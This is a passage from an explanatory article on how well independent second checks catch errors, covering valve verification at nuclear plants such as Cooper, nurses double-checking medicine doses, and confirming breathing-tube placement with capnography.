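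A plant can replace this second inspection with a functional test, in which staff run the equipment to see if it works. But the test must be safe to run, and it must prove that every valve, switch and other component involved is correctly positioned. Few simple tests can prove this. In the 1984 notice, the NRC warned plants about the closed-loop pump test described earlier, in which the pump can run normally even if a valve on the main flow path is shut.

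Under the notice, one of the two people may also verify a position from the control room if the indication is "a positive one" and the person observes it directly and documents it. The NRC did not define "positive" there, but a lamp that just goes out when a signal stops presumably does not qualify.

The NRC issued the notice because it found that, despite the 1980 rule, errors were still putting equipment out of action at "an excessive rate" in 1982, 1983 and early 1984. Some plants had not properly defined "independent verification" or "qualified personnel". Some procedures did not make clear what a worker had to do before signing off a step, so two people could sign without checking the same thing, or perhaps without checking the valve's position at all.

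The enforcement cases attached to the notice show how checks can fail even when staff carry them out. At the Rancho Seco plant in California, one of two emergency diesel generators was out of action for 29 hours and one of two high-pressure injection pumps for 66 hours, without the control room staff knowing. Operators had been filling in the log for both machines without making sure the entries were accurate, so anyone who reviewed the log would have relied on a false record. The NRC thought these entries were a major reason the plant kept running.

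At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, workers assembled a valve incorrectly, so it could not properly do either of its two jobs. The plant ran like this for more than 21 months because its periodic functional tests could not detect the fault. At Arkansas Nuclear One, three quarterly battery tests in a row produced readings outside the permitted limits, but the staff did not act on them. The test procedure listed the limits without making them grounds for failing the battery, and it was vague about what to do if a reading exceeded them.

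Turkey Point in Florida had three auxiliary feedwater pumps, one of them out of service for maintenance. Workers were installing a second set of steam lines to drive the pumps. In April 1983 an operator went to verify that valves on the new lines were shut and to hang tags on them. The operator hung the tags on the old lines instead, which supplied the two remaining pumps, and the valves there were closed. All three pumps were then unavailable until the operator realised the mistake five days later.

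### Coming back later, or watching

The 1984 notice calls for two people who work independently but gives little detail on how to keep them independent. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) guide, updated in 1998 and reaffirmed in 2001, is more specific and advises separating them by time and distance.

Turkey Point illustrates why it helps for a reviewer to work separately from the operator. A reviewer who had walked out with him could easily have stopped at the old steam lines too and watched him hang the tags on the wrong valves. If she had gone out alone with the instructions, she would have had to find the new lines herself, which was the step he got wrong, and she would have had a good chance of finding no tags there.

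The disadvantage is that the error remains in place until the reviewer arrives. That may be harmless if the plant doesn't yet need the system, but some errors cause damage immediately. DOE gives the example of a jumper, a temporary wire that connects two points in a circuit. A misplaced jumper could shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system before the reviewer finds the mistake.

In such cases the guide recommends concurrent dual verification, the method described earlier for partly open valves. For a jumper, the check is most valuable before the action begins, when the worker and the reviewer separately identify the component. For a partly open valve, the reviewer mainly needs to watch how far the worker turns it.

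Plants can combine the methods. Even when two people must install a jumper together, a third could come back later to confirm that it is in the right place. The third person should work from the circuit diagram, not from the first two people's signatures, or she may only confirm that they finished.

### Two valves chained shut at Cooper

At Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska, two valves that should have been open stayed shut for months, even though the plant had a quarterly audit and a second check of the kind the NRC required. *Cooper* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the sequence of events. *Junk Plant Cooper Is Mightily Troubled* (2017), a hostile blog post, reproduces the plant's event report.

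The valves belonged to the residual heat removal system, which can cool the reactor core and the surrounding containment building. The system has two loops, each with two large pumps. These pumps can overheat if they run with too little water passing through them, so each has a minimum flow line, a side line that keeps some water moving. In loop A, a motor-operated valve on the shared part of these lines opens automatically when the flow through a running pump drops below 2,731 gallons (about 10,300 litres) a minute. Each of the loop's two side lines also has its own hand-operated valve, V-58 on one and V-60 on the other, which normally stays open.

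On 29 September 2016, during a refuelling shutdown, workers closed both valves and tagged them so that others could work on loop A safely. When the job ended on 7 October, the instructions were to reopen the valves and seal them open. At Cooper this meant chaining and padlocking each handwheel so that nobody could turn it. An operator removed the tags and chained the valves without opening them. A second operator then wrongly confirmed that they were sealed open.

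The plant declared loop A ready for use on 20 October and reconnected to the electricity grid on 8 November. Later that month, workers audited every sealed valve in the plant. According to the event report, the audit required them to check only the seals, and the seals on V-58 and V-60 were intact.

Staff also ran the loop A pumps 15 times for various tests. None of the runs revealed the error, because each pump could work normally for some time without its side line. The longest run at low flow lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Lochbaum reports that the plant's staff later calculated it would take 32 minutes to damage a pump, while a consulting firm estimated an hour. Using the staff's figure, a test would have had to run about 14 times as long to expose the problem, and only by damaging the pump.

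Measuring the flow in the side line would have been a safer and more direct test. A reliable position light on the motor-operated valve would not have been enough, because that valve could open fully while the hand-operated valves blocked the water upstream.

On 5 February 2017, workers carrying out the next quarterly audit noticed that both valves were closed. Neither account explains what they did differently from the workers in November.

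| Check | Question it answered | Could it have revealed the closed valves? |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator, 7 October | Has someone completed the step and sealed the valves? | Yes, if the operator had checked the position correctly |
| First audit, November | Are the seals intact? | Not if workers checked only what it required |
| 15 pump runs | Do the pumps run normally? | Not in runs this short |
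| Second audit, 5 February | Are the valves sealed, and are they open? | Yes, and it did |

The seal is meant to keep a valve in the correct position, but it can also hold a valve in the wrong one. It is evidence of the correct position only if somebody checked the position before locking the chain. People who see the padlock may assume that somebody did, so different checkers may all rely on the same cue. At Cooper, the second operator's confirmation and the first audit both gave staff more reason to trust the seals, but neither was good evidence that the valves were open.

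Lochbaum says the valves were improperly closed for 89 days, which matches the time from the plant's reconnection to the grid until the discovery. But workers should have opened them on 7 October, 121 days before the second audit. The plant did not need the loop for some of that time, because all the fuel was out of the reactor. The 121-day figure is the better measure of how long the checks failed to find the error.

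The pumps were undamaged. Staff compared pressure and vibration readings from the previous two years of tests and found no change since before the shutdown. But if a small or medium-sized pipe had broken, the pumps would have started automatically and been unable to push water into the reactor until its pressure fell. Lochbaum estimates that, with the valves closed, the two pumps in loop A could have overheated about an hour into such an accident, leaving the plant dependent on loop B and its other cooling systems.

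Those backups were not always available. When the NRC (2017) announced a special inspection of Cooper, it said that maintenance and testing on the second heat removal system might have left both systems unavailable for about 72 hours. After the inspection, the NRC cited the plant for running with loop A out of action longer than the seven days its licence allowed, and for an inadequate audit procedure. It rated both violations Green, its lowest level of safety significance.

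A separate NRC assessment, the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018), estimates that the situation at Cooper raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in a million, whereas a Green rating means an increase of less than 1 in a million. The NRC calls an event an accident precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million. An inspection finding covers the risk from one failing by the plant, but the precursor programme also includes everything else that was out of action at the time, which at Cooper included another reactor cooling system and an emergency transformer. The risk was still small, but someone who assessed the valves alone would have underestimated it.

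The plant said the cause was inadequate standards for operators' performance and for tracking equipment positions. Its event report in *Junk Plant Cooper Is Mightily Troubled* describes training in attention to detail and plans for managers to reinforce expectations. It also lists other recent errors, including a wrongly fitted bulb that kept a warning light on and a pressure adjustment that made the control room's instruments show too little water in the reactor. In late February 2017, weeks after the discovery, someone at the plant incorrectly installed seals on two more valves.

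Better attention might have helped the two operators in October. It would have helped less in the November audit, whose instructions didn't require anyone to look at the valve position. The NRC's finding on the audit procedure addressed that omission more directly.

An event report published by the NRC describes a similar failure in another plant's emergency feedwater system. A worker had not fully opened a valve, and the independent verification was inadequate and did not catch the error. Staff corrected the valve and also checked other locked valves that the same two people had positioned, all of which were in the correct position. This was sensible because two people who have missed one error together may have missed others.

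### When the valve itself gives the wrong impression

The workers who found the error at Cooper still had to infer what was happening inside the valves. A person can turn a handwheel or see a stem move, but cannot see the disc inside the valve that stops the water. If the disc has separated from the stem, the stem can move to "open" while the disc stays where it is.

This type of failure disabled a high-pressure emergency cooling system at the LaSalle plant in Illinois, and the plant's owner reported it in 2017. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* notes that workers had run the recommended diagnostic tests on the valve in 2015 without finding a problem. It also reports that one plant owner had taken apart 26 potentially susceptible valves of the same general design and found problems with 24 of them, which suggests that the fault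 was not a freak event. Two people who independently looked at the stem of a broken valve could agree and both be wrong, so a flow measurement would be a much better second check.

Simple gauges can mislead people too. The NRC's 2017 results include a damaged bearing in an auxiliary feedwater pump at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The cause was an incorrectly marked sight glass, a small window through which staff check the level of lubricating oil. Anyone who compared the oil with the mark, however carefully, would have misjudged the level, so a second person repeating the check would not have caught the error. A reviewer would have to check the mark itself, for example against the manufacturer's drawing.

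A nuclear plant can go for years without finding a serious fault, despite routine inspections and tests. Between 2008 and 2017 the NRC's programme identified 99 precursors in which equipment was degraded or unavailable but no accident sequence had begun. In 24% of them the condition had existed for at least 10 years. These cases include many kinds of fault besides valves in the wrong position, so they don't measure how well second checks work.

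### The case against extra checks

In its 1984 notice, the NRC acknowledged the concern that independent verification took too much time and implied a lack of confidence in operators, but called this view "shortsighted". It replied that even the best operators occasionally make errors, and that a second check is necessary where the consequences could be extreme.

That answers the complaint about confidence well, but it deals only partly with the time that checking takes. An hour spent checking an unimportant valve isn't available for checking an important one. The NRC did not give figures for the time checks took or the errors they caught. It argued that proper verification could have prevented many of the events that led to enforcement action since Three Mile Island. This is plausible, but regulators are more likely to hear about checks that fail than checks that succeed, and the notice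 has no comparison between plants with more and less checking. The plants that seemed to do well also had explicit checklists and had trained their staff in what to do, how and why, which may partly explain their results.

Another objection is that the first person may take less care, knowing that someone else will check. The NRC did not address this in its reply. In Cymek's search task, described earlier, first inspectors spent longer on each image than people working alone, which is some evidence against this objection. But those inspectors were not plant operators, and neither account of Cooper shows whether the first operator was relying on the second.

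Checking a valve's position can take little time. On the morning of the discovery at Cooper, staff declared the two pumps inoperable at 7:56. By 10:41 they had opened both valves, independently verified their positions, sealed them and declared the pumps operable again. A correct check in October would have taken part of those 2 hours and 45 minutes, while the error left one of the plant's safety systems impaired for months.

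DOE advises facilities to decide in writing which equipment needs independent verification, because not all of it does. A plant can also verify more during the checks it already makes. Cooper's first audit had already sent workers to V-58 and V-60, and checking whether the valves were open would have taken little extra time.

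## Two nurses checking one dose of medicine

Once a nurse has injected a drug, nobody can see what it was or how much the patient received, whereas a reviewer can inspect a valve again the next day. The empty vial shows only what the nurse opened, and the chart shows what she meant to give. A blood test can sometimes reveal an overdose, but someone has to suspect one first. Harm may take hours to appear, and it can look like a symptom of the illness. For example, staff may blame an infection for drowsiness caused by too much morphine.

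Hospitals put the check before the injection, while a second nurse can still compare the vial and syringe with the order. Many require this *double check* for high-risk drugs. Some children's hospitals require it for most drugs, partly because staff have to calculate many doses from the child's weight. The nurses should verify the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

### One calculation, checked two ways

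Suppose a doctor orders 0.1 mg of a painkiller per kilogram of body weight for a child whose chart gives a weight of 18 kg. The drug comes in 2 mL vials that contain 10 mg in each millilitre. The nurse has to do two sums:

dose = 18 kg × 0.1 mg per kg = 1.8 mg

volume = 1.8 mg ÷ 10 mg per mL = 0.18 mL

The first nurse correctly calculates a dose of 1.8 mg but forgets to convert it to millilitres. She draws up 1.8 mL, which contains 18 mg, ten times the correct dose.

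In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and the vial, says "this is his 1.8 of painkiller", and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague reads the label on the vial, multiplies 18 by 0.1, gets 1.8, sees the plunger at 1.8 and signs. The drug, the arithmetic and the syringe all match what she heard. She misses the error because the first nurse gave her a number without a unit, and she had no reason to work out the volume herself.

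In an independent check, the second nurse starts from the order and the vial without hearing the first nurse's answer. She does both calculations and writes down 0.18 mL before looking at the syringe. Her volume and the volume in the syringe differ by a factor of ten, so neither nurse gives the drug until they know why.

In *Independent Double Checks* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, warns against priming the second nurse with the expected answer, as when a nurse holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" ISMP expects independent checks to work well on one person's slips, such as a miscalculation, because a second person will rarely make the same one. It expects them to work less well on errors caused by the nurses' surroundings, such as a badly designed label, because the same label can mislead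 the second nurse.

Now suppose the child actually weighs 18 pounds, about 8 kg, but someone entered the weight in the chart as 18 kg. Two nurses who work separately will both arrive at 0.18 mL, and the child will get more than twice the intended dose. Both nurses rely on the chart, a shared cue, so repeating the calculation cannot expose the mistake. Looking at the child might, because an 18 kg child is usually about five years old and an 8 kg child is usually a baby.

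### A randomised trial of independent checks

The strongest evidence on independent checks comes from a simulation. In *Is Independent Double-Checking Superior to Single-Checking in Medication Administration Error Detection?*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs across 41 two-hour sessions, giving some sets of medicines after a single check and others after an independent double check. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. They also planted errors in the sets, so the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error across 1,160 doses.

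| | Errors found by single check | Errors found by independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

The ratios adjust for other differences between the conditions, so they don't exactly match the raw percentages. Overall, the second nurse helped, but the interval runs from almost no increase in errors found to an increase of about a fifth. All of the benefit came from the experienced nurses. Double checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

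Adding a second nurse helps much less than it would if the two nurses' misses were independent. Nurses working alone missed about 34% of the errors, so two independent nurses should both miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%.

One reason is that the first nurse in a pair tried less hard. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first nurse in a double check. If they found 73% of errors alone, they found only about 58% as the first of two, and the second nurse had to catch the difference before the pair did better than one nurse alone. Johanna Westbrook, who led the trial, wrote in a hospital trade magazine that the drop was 10% for nurses in general (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 2026).

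That figure allows a rough estimate of how much the two checks depended on each other. If the first nurse in each pair missed about 40% of the errors and the pair missed 22%, the second nurse missed about 55% of the errors the first had missed. The THERP formulas give 43% for moderate dependence and 67% for high dependence. Neither nurse knew the other's result, so priming can't explain the dependence. Some errors were presumably difficult for both nurses to catch, and the second nurse may also have tried less hard.

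The result conflicts with Cymek's search experiment, in which neither inspector put in less effort when the second could not see the first one's marks. Nurses have more to do at once than people searching for a letter, and they know their partners, so the trial is probably better evidence about hospitals.

The study was a simulation in which nurses had about one error to find for every two doses. People find more errors when errors are common, so detection on a real ward could be worse. The comparison by experience also used smaller groups than the main result did. It is unclear why early-career nurses did better alone than their senior colleagues, though they may have followed each step more closely.

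### What nurses do on the wards

Westbrook and her colleagues had earlier studied how nurses checked medicines in practice at a children's hospital in Sydney. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded each drug and how the nurses checked it. A separate reviewer, who did not know which doses had been double-checked, then compared each dose with the child's records to find errors.

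The hospital's policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do them. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of them (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and skipped some or all of the check for the other 6.5%.

According to Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine*, a summary of the study, observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. Most errors were minor departures from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, but between 11% and 13% could have caused moderate to serious harm. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

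The study is good evidence that primed checks do little for routine doses, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work. The comparison is also weaker than a trial, because nurses may have skipped required checks on the simpler doses. Checking beforehand could not have caught some of the errors, such as injecting a drug too fast, which happens after the second nurse has checked the syringe.

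A double check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests that they asked when they were unsure. A nurse with a particular doubt gives her colleague something to look for. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, so they may have been taking more care anyway.

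Other research gives practical reasons for the lack of independence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free second nurse hindered double-checking. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Poor checking also occurs outside busy wards. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

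### What the older studies found

*Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, a systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), found 13 studies of double checks in hospitals and rated three as good quality. One of these three found significantly fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduced errors.

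One of the good-quality studies was *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* by Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018). They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use either a single or a double check while treating a simulated patient with sepsis. The scenario contained two planted errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

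All of the pairs who double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. Only 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs. A nurse could catch the wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but to catch the wrong dose she had to question a calculation. Sometimes the second nurse made things worse by hurrying her colleague or by reassuring her when she had rightly become suspicious. The effects were larger than in the 2026 trial, but they come from only two errors and 43 pairs.

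*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes an older trial on real wards, a 46-week study in an Australian geriatric hospital where wards switched between one nurse and two. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. Using two nurses took about 17 more hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or roughly 20 hours for each error avoided. Whether that is worth it depends on how harmful the errors were, and the clinical benefit was uncertain. The error rates are hundreds of times lower than in the Sydney study, probably because the Sydney observers compared every dose with the records and counted even small departures from them.

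Alsulami and colleagues also discuss a Glasgow children's hospital where 130 of 195 reported medication errors had occurred despite a double check. This figure is hard to interpret unless we know how many doses the staff double-checked. If they double-checked 90% of doses, the other doses went wrong more than four times as often. If they double-checked half, the double-checked doses went wrong twice as often.

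### What a barcode scan can and cannot catch

Many hospitals now use barcode scanners to do part of the second nurse's job. The nurse scans a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the electronic order. Fatigue and deference to senior colleagues don't affect the scanner, and ISMP considers it more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient.

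The scan only checks that the medicine matches the order, so it cannot detect a mistake in the order. *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), a newsletter article from Patient Safety Solutions, describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who should have had 10. The nurse scanned the insulin and the wristband, and the computer confirmed that they matched the order. After giving the injection, she began to worry about the dose. A blood test showed that the patient's sugar was dangerously low, and she gave him glucose. His earlier records confirmed that his usual dose was 10 units.

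She caught the error because she asked whether the dose made sense for this patient. A second nurse who had only compared the syringe with the order would have missed it, as the scanner did.

| Error | Second nurse, checking independently | Barcode scan |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse picks up the wrong drug or goes to the wrong patient | May catch it | Should catch it |
| Nurse draws up 1.8 mL instead of 0.18 mL | Should catch it by redoing the sums | Misses it, because the code identifies the vial and not the amount in the syringe |
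| Nurse sets an infusion pump wrongly or connects the wrong line | May catch it at the bedside | Usually misses it |
| Doctor orders ten times the right dose | Catches it only if she questions the order | Misses it, because the medicine matches the order |
| Someone records the weight in pounds as kilograms | Catches it only if she questions the weight | Misses it |

How well the second nurse checks depends partly on her instructions. In a Toronto simulation that Alsulami and colleagues describe, ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with an old checklist and with a new one that specifically told them to check the patient's identity. They caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new one. The new list did not significantly change how many pump-programming errors they caught.

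Barcode scanners also help only in areas that have them. Patient Safety Solutions cites a fatal accident at Vanderbilt, an American hospital, in which a nurse working in an area without barcode scanning mistakenly gave a drug that paralyses the muscles.

Scanners and nurses seem to stop different errors. Joint Commission's *New Study Identifies How Intensive Care Units Prevent Patient Harm Before It Occurs* (2026) reports on 288 near misses in intensive care at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. Nurses stopped 41% of them and barcode scanners 31%. The nurses' work included following up orders that looked odd, which a scanner can't do. But near misses are only the errors that were caught, so we can't tell from these shares how many errors got past both.

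### Whether to keep the second nurse

One American hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs in its 24-bed children's intensive care unit. Patient Safety Solutions summarises the results, which cover 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months. Reported medication errors, deaths and length of stay were no worse with single checks. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check. Much of the difference was time spent finding a second nurse, and the first nurse's computer stayed locked until the second nurse signed.

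*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) gives social loafing as one of its reasons for single checks. It argues that hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering, where a backup component does not work less well because another one is working.

These results make it unlikely that dropping the requirement caused a disaster, but they can't rule out a modest rise in errors. Staff don't report every error, and most errors are too minor to change how long a child stays in hospital. The unit also had barcode scanning and computerised dose calculations, so a hospital without them could get a different result.

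Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She argues that nurses could put the time to better use, and that waiting for a second nurse delays pain relief and antibiotics. At the Sydney hospital, each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

ISMP had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019). It objected that most of the studies in the systematic review were of poor or fair quality, that most did not distinguish independent checks from primed ones, and that more than half covered all types of medicine instead of a few high-risk drugs. ISMP also said that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double checks, but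 it counted any reduction, including ones that could easily be due to chance.

ISMP recommends that hospitals reserve double checks for a few points where an error would be especially dangerous and no other safeguard would catch it, rather than use them for every dose or even every high-risk drug. In chemotherapy, for example, a doctor, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all calculate the patient's body surface area while nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having one of those people check the day instead would help more than adding another calculation.

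This is a sensible reply to the review, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting nurses to check independently. The Sydney hospital had a clear policy, and its nurses checked independently only 1% of the time. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards. They might manage if they had far fewer checks to do, but there is little evidence on this.

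ISMP is also too optimistic about the benefit. It cites detection rates of up to 95% and calculates that a double check could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. The 95% figures come from studies of pharmacy work, where the checker often gets the finished product later and in a separate place. Pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial detected 78% of errors.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey, covered 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. If selective checking were the cause, units that did no double checks should have done at least as badly, but they were not significantly worse than units that checked everything. Selective units may have reported more errors because units that treat sicker babies, or report errors more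 honestly, are more likely to single out high-risk drugs.

The two sides agree that a second nurse shouldn't check every dose, and disagree mainly about who should choose which doses get checked. Westbrook would let the nurse at the bedside choose, and the lower error rate for optional checks in Sydney gives her some support. But nurses can't ask for help with errors they don't suspect, which is a good reason to keep checks compulsory for a short list of drugs that could kill. The experienced nurses' results in the 2026 trial suggest that such checks could be worthwhile if hospitals give people time to do them separately.

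Researchers in Bradford and York plan to help wards at three hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service cut routine double checks and support nurses in checking alone. They estimate that double checks cost the health service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. They will use the study, registered with ISRCTN (2026), a public registry of medical research, to find out whether a full trial is practical. Observers will count medication errors before and after the change, but there will be no randomised comparison group. The study is due to finish in April 2028.

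## Breathing tubes placed in the gullet by mistake

Before many operations, and in many emergencies, a doctor passes a plastic tube through an unconscious patient's mouth and into the windpipe so that staff can push oxygen into the lungs. This is called intubation. The entrance to the windpipe lies directly in front of the gullet, which leads to the stomach. The doctor lifts the tongue with a laryngoscope, a blade with a light, and looks for the vocal cords, which mark the way into the windpipe. Once she removes the blade, nobody can see where the tip of the tube is.

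If the tip of the tube is in the gullet, the oxygen goes into the stomach. Patients usually breathe pure oxygen beforehand, which builds up a reserve that can keep their blood oxygen normal at first. When the reserve runs out, brain damage or death can follow within minutes. Staff who notice in time can take the tube out, give oxygen through a mask and try again.

Placing the tube in the gullet by mistake is fairly common. *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022), an international consensus guideline, cites a study of critically ill patients in which it happened in 1 of every 18 emergency intubations. Cases in which staff do not notice the mistake are much rarer. The Fourth National Audit Project (NAP4), a British audit of serious airway complications published in 2011, received reports of nine. Three happened during anaesthesia for surgery, four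 in intensive care and two in emergency departments. Six of the patients died and one suffered brain damage.

Chrimes and colleagues estimate from the audit's figures that an unnoticed misplaced tube causes severe harm in about 1 in 1,000,000 intubations for anaesthesia, 1 in 15,000 in intensive care and 1 in 10,000 in emergency departments. They warn that these estimates are very uncertain. The error can go unnoticed far more often outside hospital. In a Dutch study, *The impact of video laryngoscopy on the first-pass success rate*, ambulance nurses had intubated 246 patients before a helicopter team arrived, and 42 of those patients (17%) had the tube in the gullet.

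### Signs that also appear when the tube is misplaced

Doctors have traditionally watched for the chest to rise and mist to form inside the tube, and listened for breath sounds with a stethoscope. They also rely on their memory of seeing the tube pass between the vocal cords. Hansel, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical tests for confirming tracheal intubation or excluding oesophageal intubation*, pooled the studies of how often such signs appear when the tube is in the wrong place.

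| Sign | Share of misplaced tubes that show it (95% confidence interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mist in the tube | 69% (43% to 87%) | 3 studies, 115 participants |
| Breath sounds over the lungs | 14% (8% to 23%) | 3 studies, 217 participants |
| Reassuring sounds over the lungs and upper abdomen | 18% (8% to 36%) | 4 studies, 506 participants |
| Chest rise | Not known | 1 study, not in humans |
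| Air returns to an oesophageal detector | 5% (2% to 9%) | 25 studies, 3,024 participants |

Misting inside the tube is a weak sign of correct placement because it appears after most failures as well as after successes. Breath sounds are more useful, but they still give false reassurance in 14% of cases where the tube is in the gullet. Hansel and colleagues argue that this is far too often, because a test for an error this deadly must almost never mislead. The oesophageal detector is a bulb or syringe that draws air back through the tube. Air comes easily from the windpipe, which is stiff, but the gullet collapses under suction.

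Listening may also work less well in practice than in these studies. *Focus on POCUS*, a study of ultrasound, cites earlier work in which the chest sounded normal in 48% of accidental gullet intubations. Chrimes and colleagues reviewed cases that staff had failed to recognise, and everyone who had listened to the lungs reported hearing breath sounds. This means that breath sounds are least reliable in the cases where a team most needs them. The review doesn't show that a misplaced tube always produces them, because if the lungs had been silent, staff would probably have found the error and the case would not have been included.

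A doctor may remember seeing the tube enter the windpipe when it is actually in the gullet. She may have mistaken the gullet's opening for the vocal cords, because a forceful push with the blade can blanch the opening's edges until they look like cords. Or the tube may have moved after she correctly saw it go in. *A Synopsis of Contemporary Anesthesia Airway Management* describes how this can happen when someone presses on the patient's neck to improve the view. The tip passes the cords but stops at the point of pressure. When that person lets go, the windpipe springs forward, the tip drops out, and the doctor pushes the tube down the gullet.

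### Why agreement adds so little

Joseph Parker was 18 when an ambulance took him to Southmead Hospital in Bristol in February 2022 after a drug overdose. One doctor inserted a breathing tube while another supervised. According to the coroner's report, *Joseph Parker* (Voisin, 2024), both said they had seen the vocal cords on a video screen and had watched a thin guide, over which the tube slides, enter the windpipe. One also mentioned chest movement, breath sounds and fogging in the tube. A third doctor later found the tube in the gullet, and Joseph died of the resulting brain injury.

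Two doctors and five signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the signs have the same cause. Each squeeze of the bag pushes gas through the tube, which can move the chest, make a noise and leave mist whether the gas enters the lungs or the stomach. A second doctor listening with her own stethoscope can catch a colleague's mishearing, but if the sound comes from the stomach, she will hear it too and could be misled in the same way.

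Combining signs doesn't help much either. A doctor who has already heard breath sounds learns very little from also seeing mist in the tube. If the two signs were unrelated, both would appear in about 10% of misplaced tubes (0.69 × 0.14). The same gas causes both, so the figure is probably higher, though it can't exceed the 14% for breath sounds alone.

A second person is much more useful if she looks again with a laryngoscope. In the cases Chrimes and colleagues reviewed, the person who had placed the tube never found the error by looking a second time, but a different person often did. She was not defending her own memory of a successful intubation, and she was looking at where the tube was now.

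### Measuring exhaled carbon dioxide

The body constantly produces carbon dioxide, which the blood carries to the lungs and the patient breathes out. A *capnograph* measures the carbon dioxide in the gas passing through the tube. The most useful kind draws a continuous graph that rises with each breath out and falls with each breath in. If the tube is in the gullet, the graph is usually flat because the stomach has no steady supply of carbon dioxide.

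A capnograph is a direct sensor, unlike the valve lamp at Three Mile Island. It responds to gas coming back from the lungs, which is closer to the doctor's goal than the position of the tube is. If a tube is in the windpipe but blocked by blood or vomit, the graph is flat, just as it is when the tube is in the gullet, and the patient still needs a working airway.

Carbon dioxide can come from the stomach for a few breaths, for example if the patient has had a fizzy drink or an antacid, or if someone gave rescue breaths. The 2022 guideline therefore asks for "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide", which has to meet all four of these criteria:

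- The level rises when the patient breathes out and falls when she breathes in.
- The peaks stay the same height or grow over at least seven breaths.
- The peaks are more than 1 kilopascal (7.5 mmHg) above the baseline.
- The reading makes sense for this patient.

The seven breaths give any gas in the stomach time to wash out. The last criterion covers rare cases that meet the other three, such as when a patient has a hole between the windpipe and the gullet.

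Chrimes and colleagues say that a good graph rules out the gullet but does not prove that the tube is correctly placed, since the tip may be above the vocal cords or too far down, in the airway to one lung. This result also holds only for the moment of the reading. A tube can slip out when staff move the patient or press on her chest, so they have to keep watching.

Many teams don't use the sensor. *Airway management in critically ill patients* summarises a study of such patients in 29 countries, in which staff confirmed only 25% of intubations with a capnograph that draws a graph. Teams in some places use capnography much more often. A German trauma registry recorded it after 84% of intubations outside hospital in 2015 and 89% in 2022, according to *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline*.

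### The death of Glenda Logsdail

In August 2020 Glenda Logsdail, a 61-year-old former radiographer, went into Milton Keynes University Hospital with appendicitis. The coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Cummings, 2021) describes what happened in the anaesthetic room. The consultant anaesthetist let a senior theatre practitioner try to intubate her as an impromptu training exercise. That attempt failed and used up about a minute of her oxygen reserve. The consultant then put the tube in her gullet.

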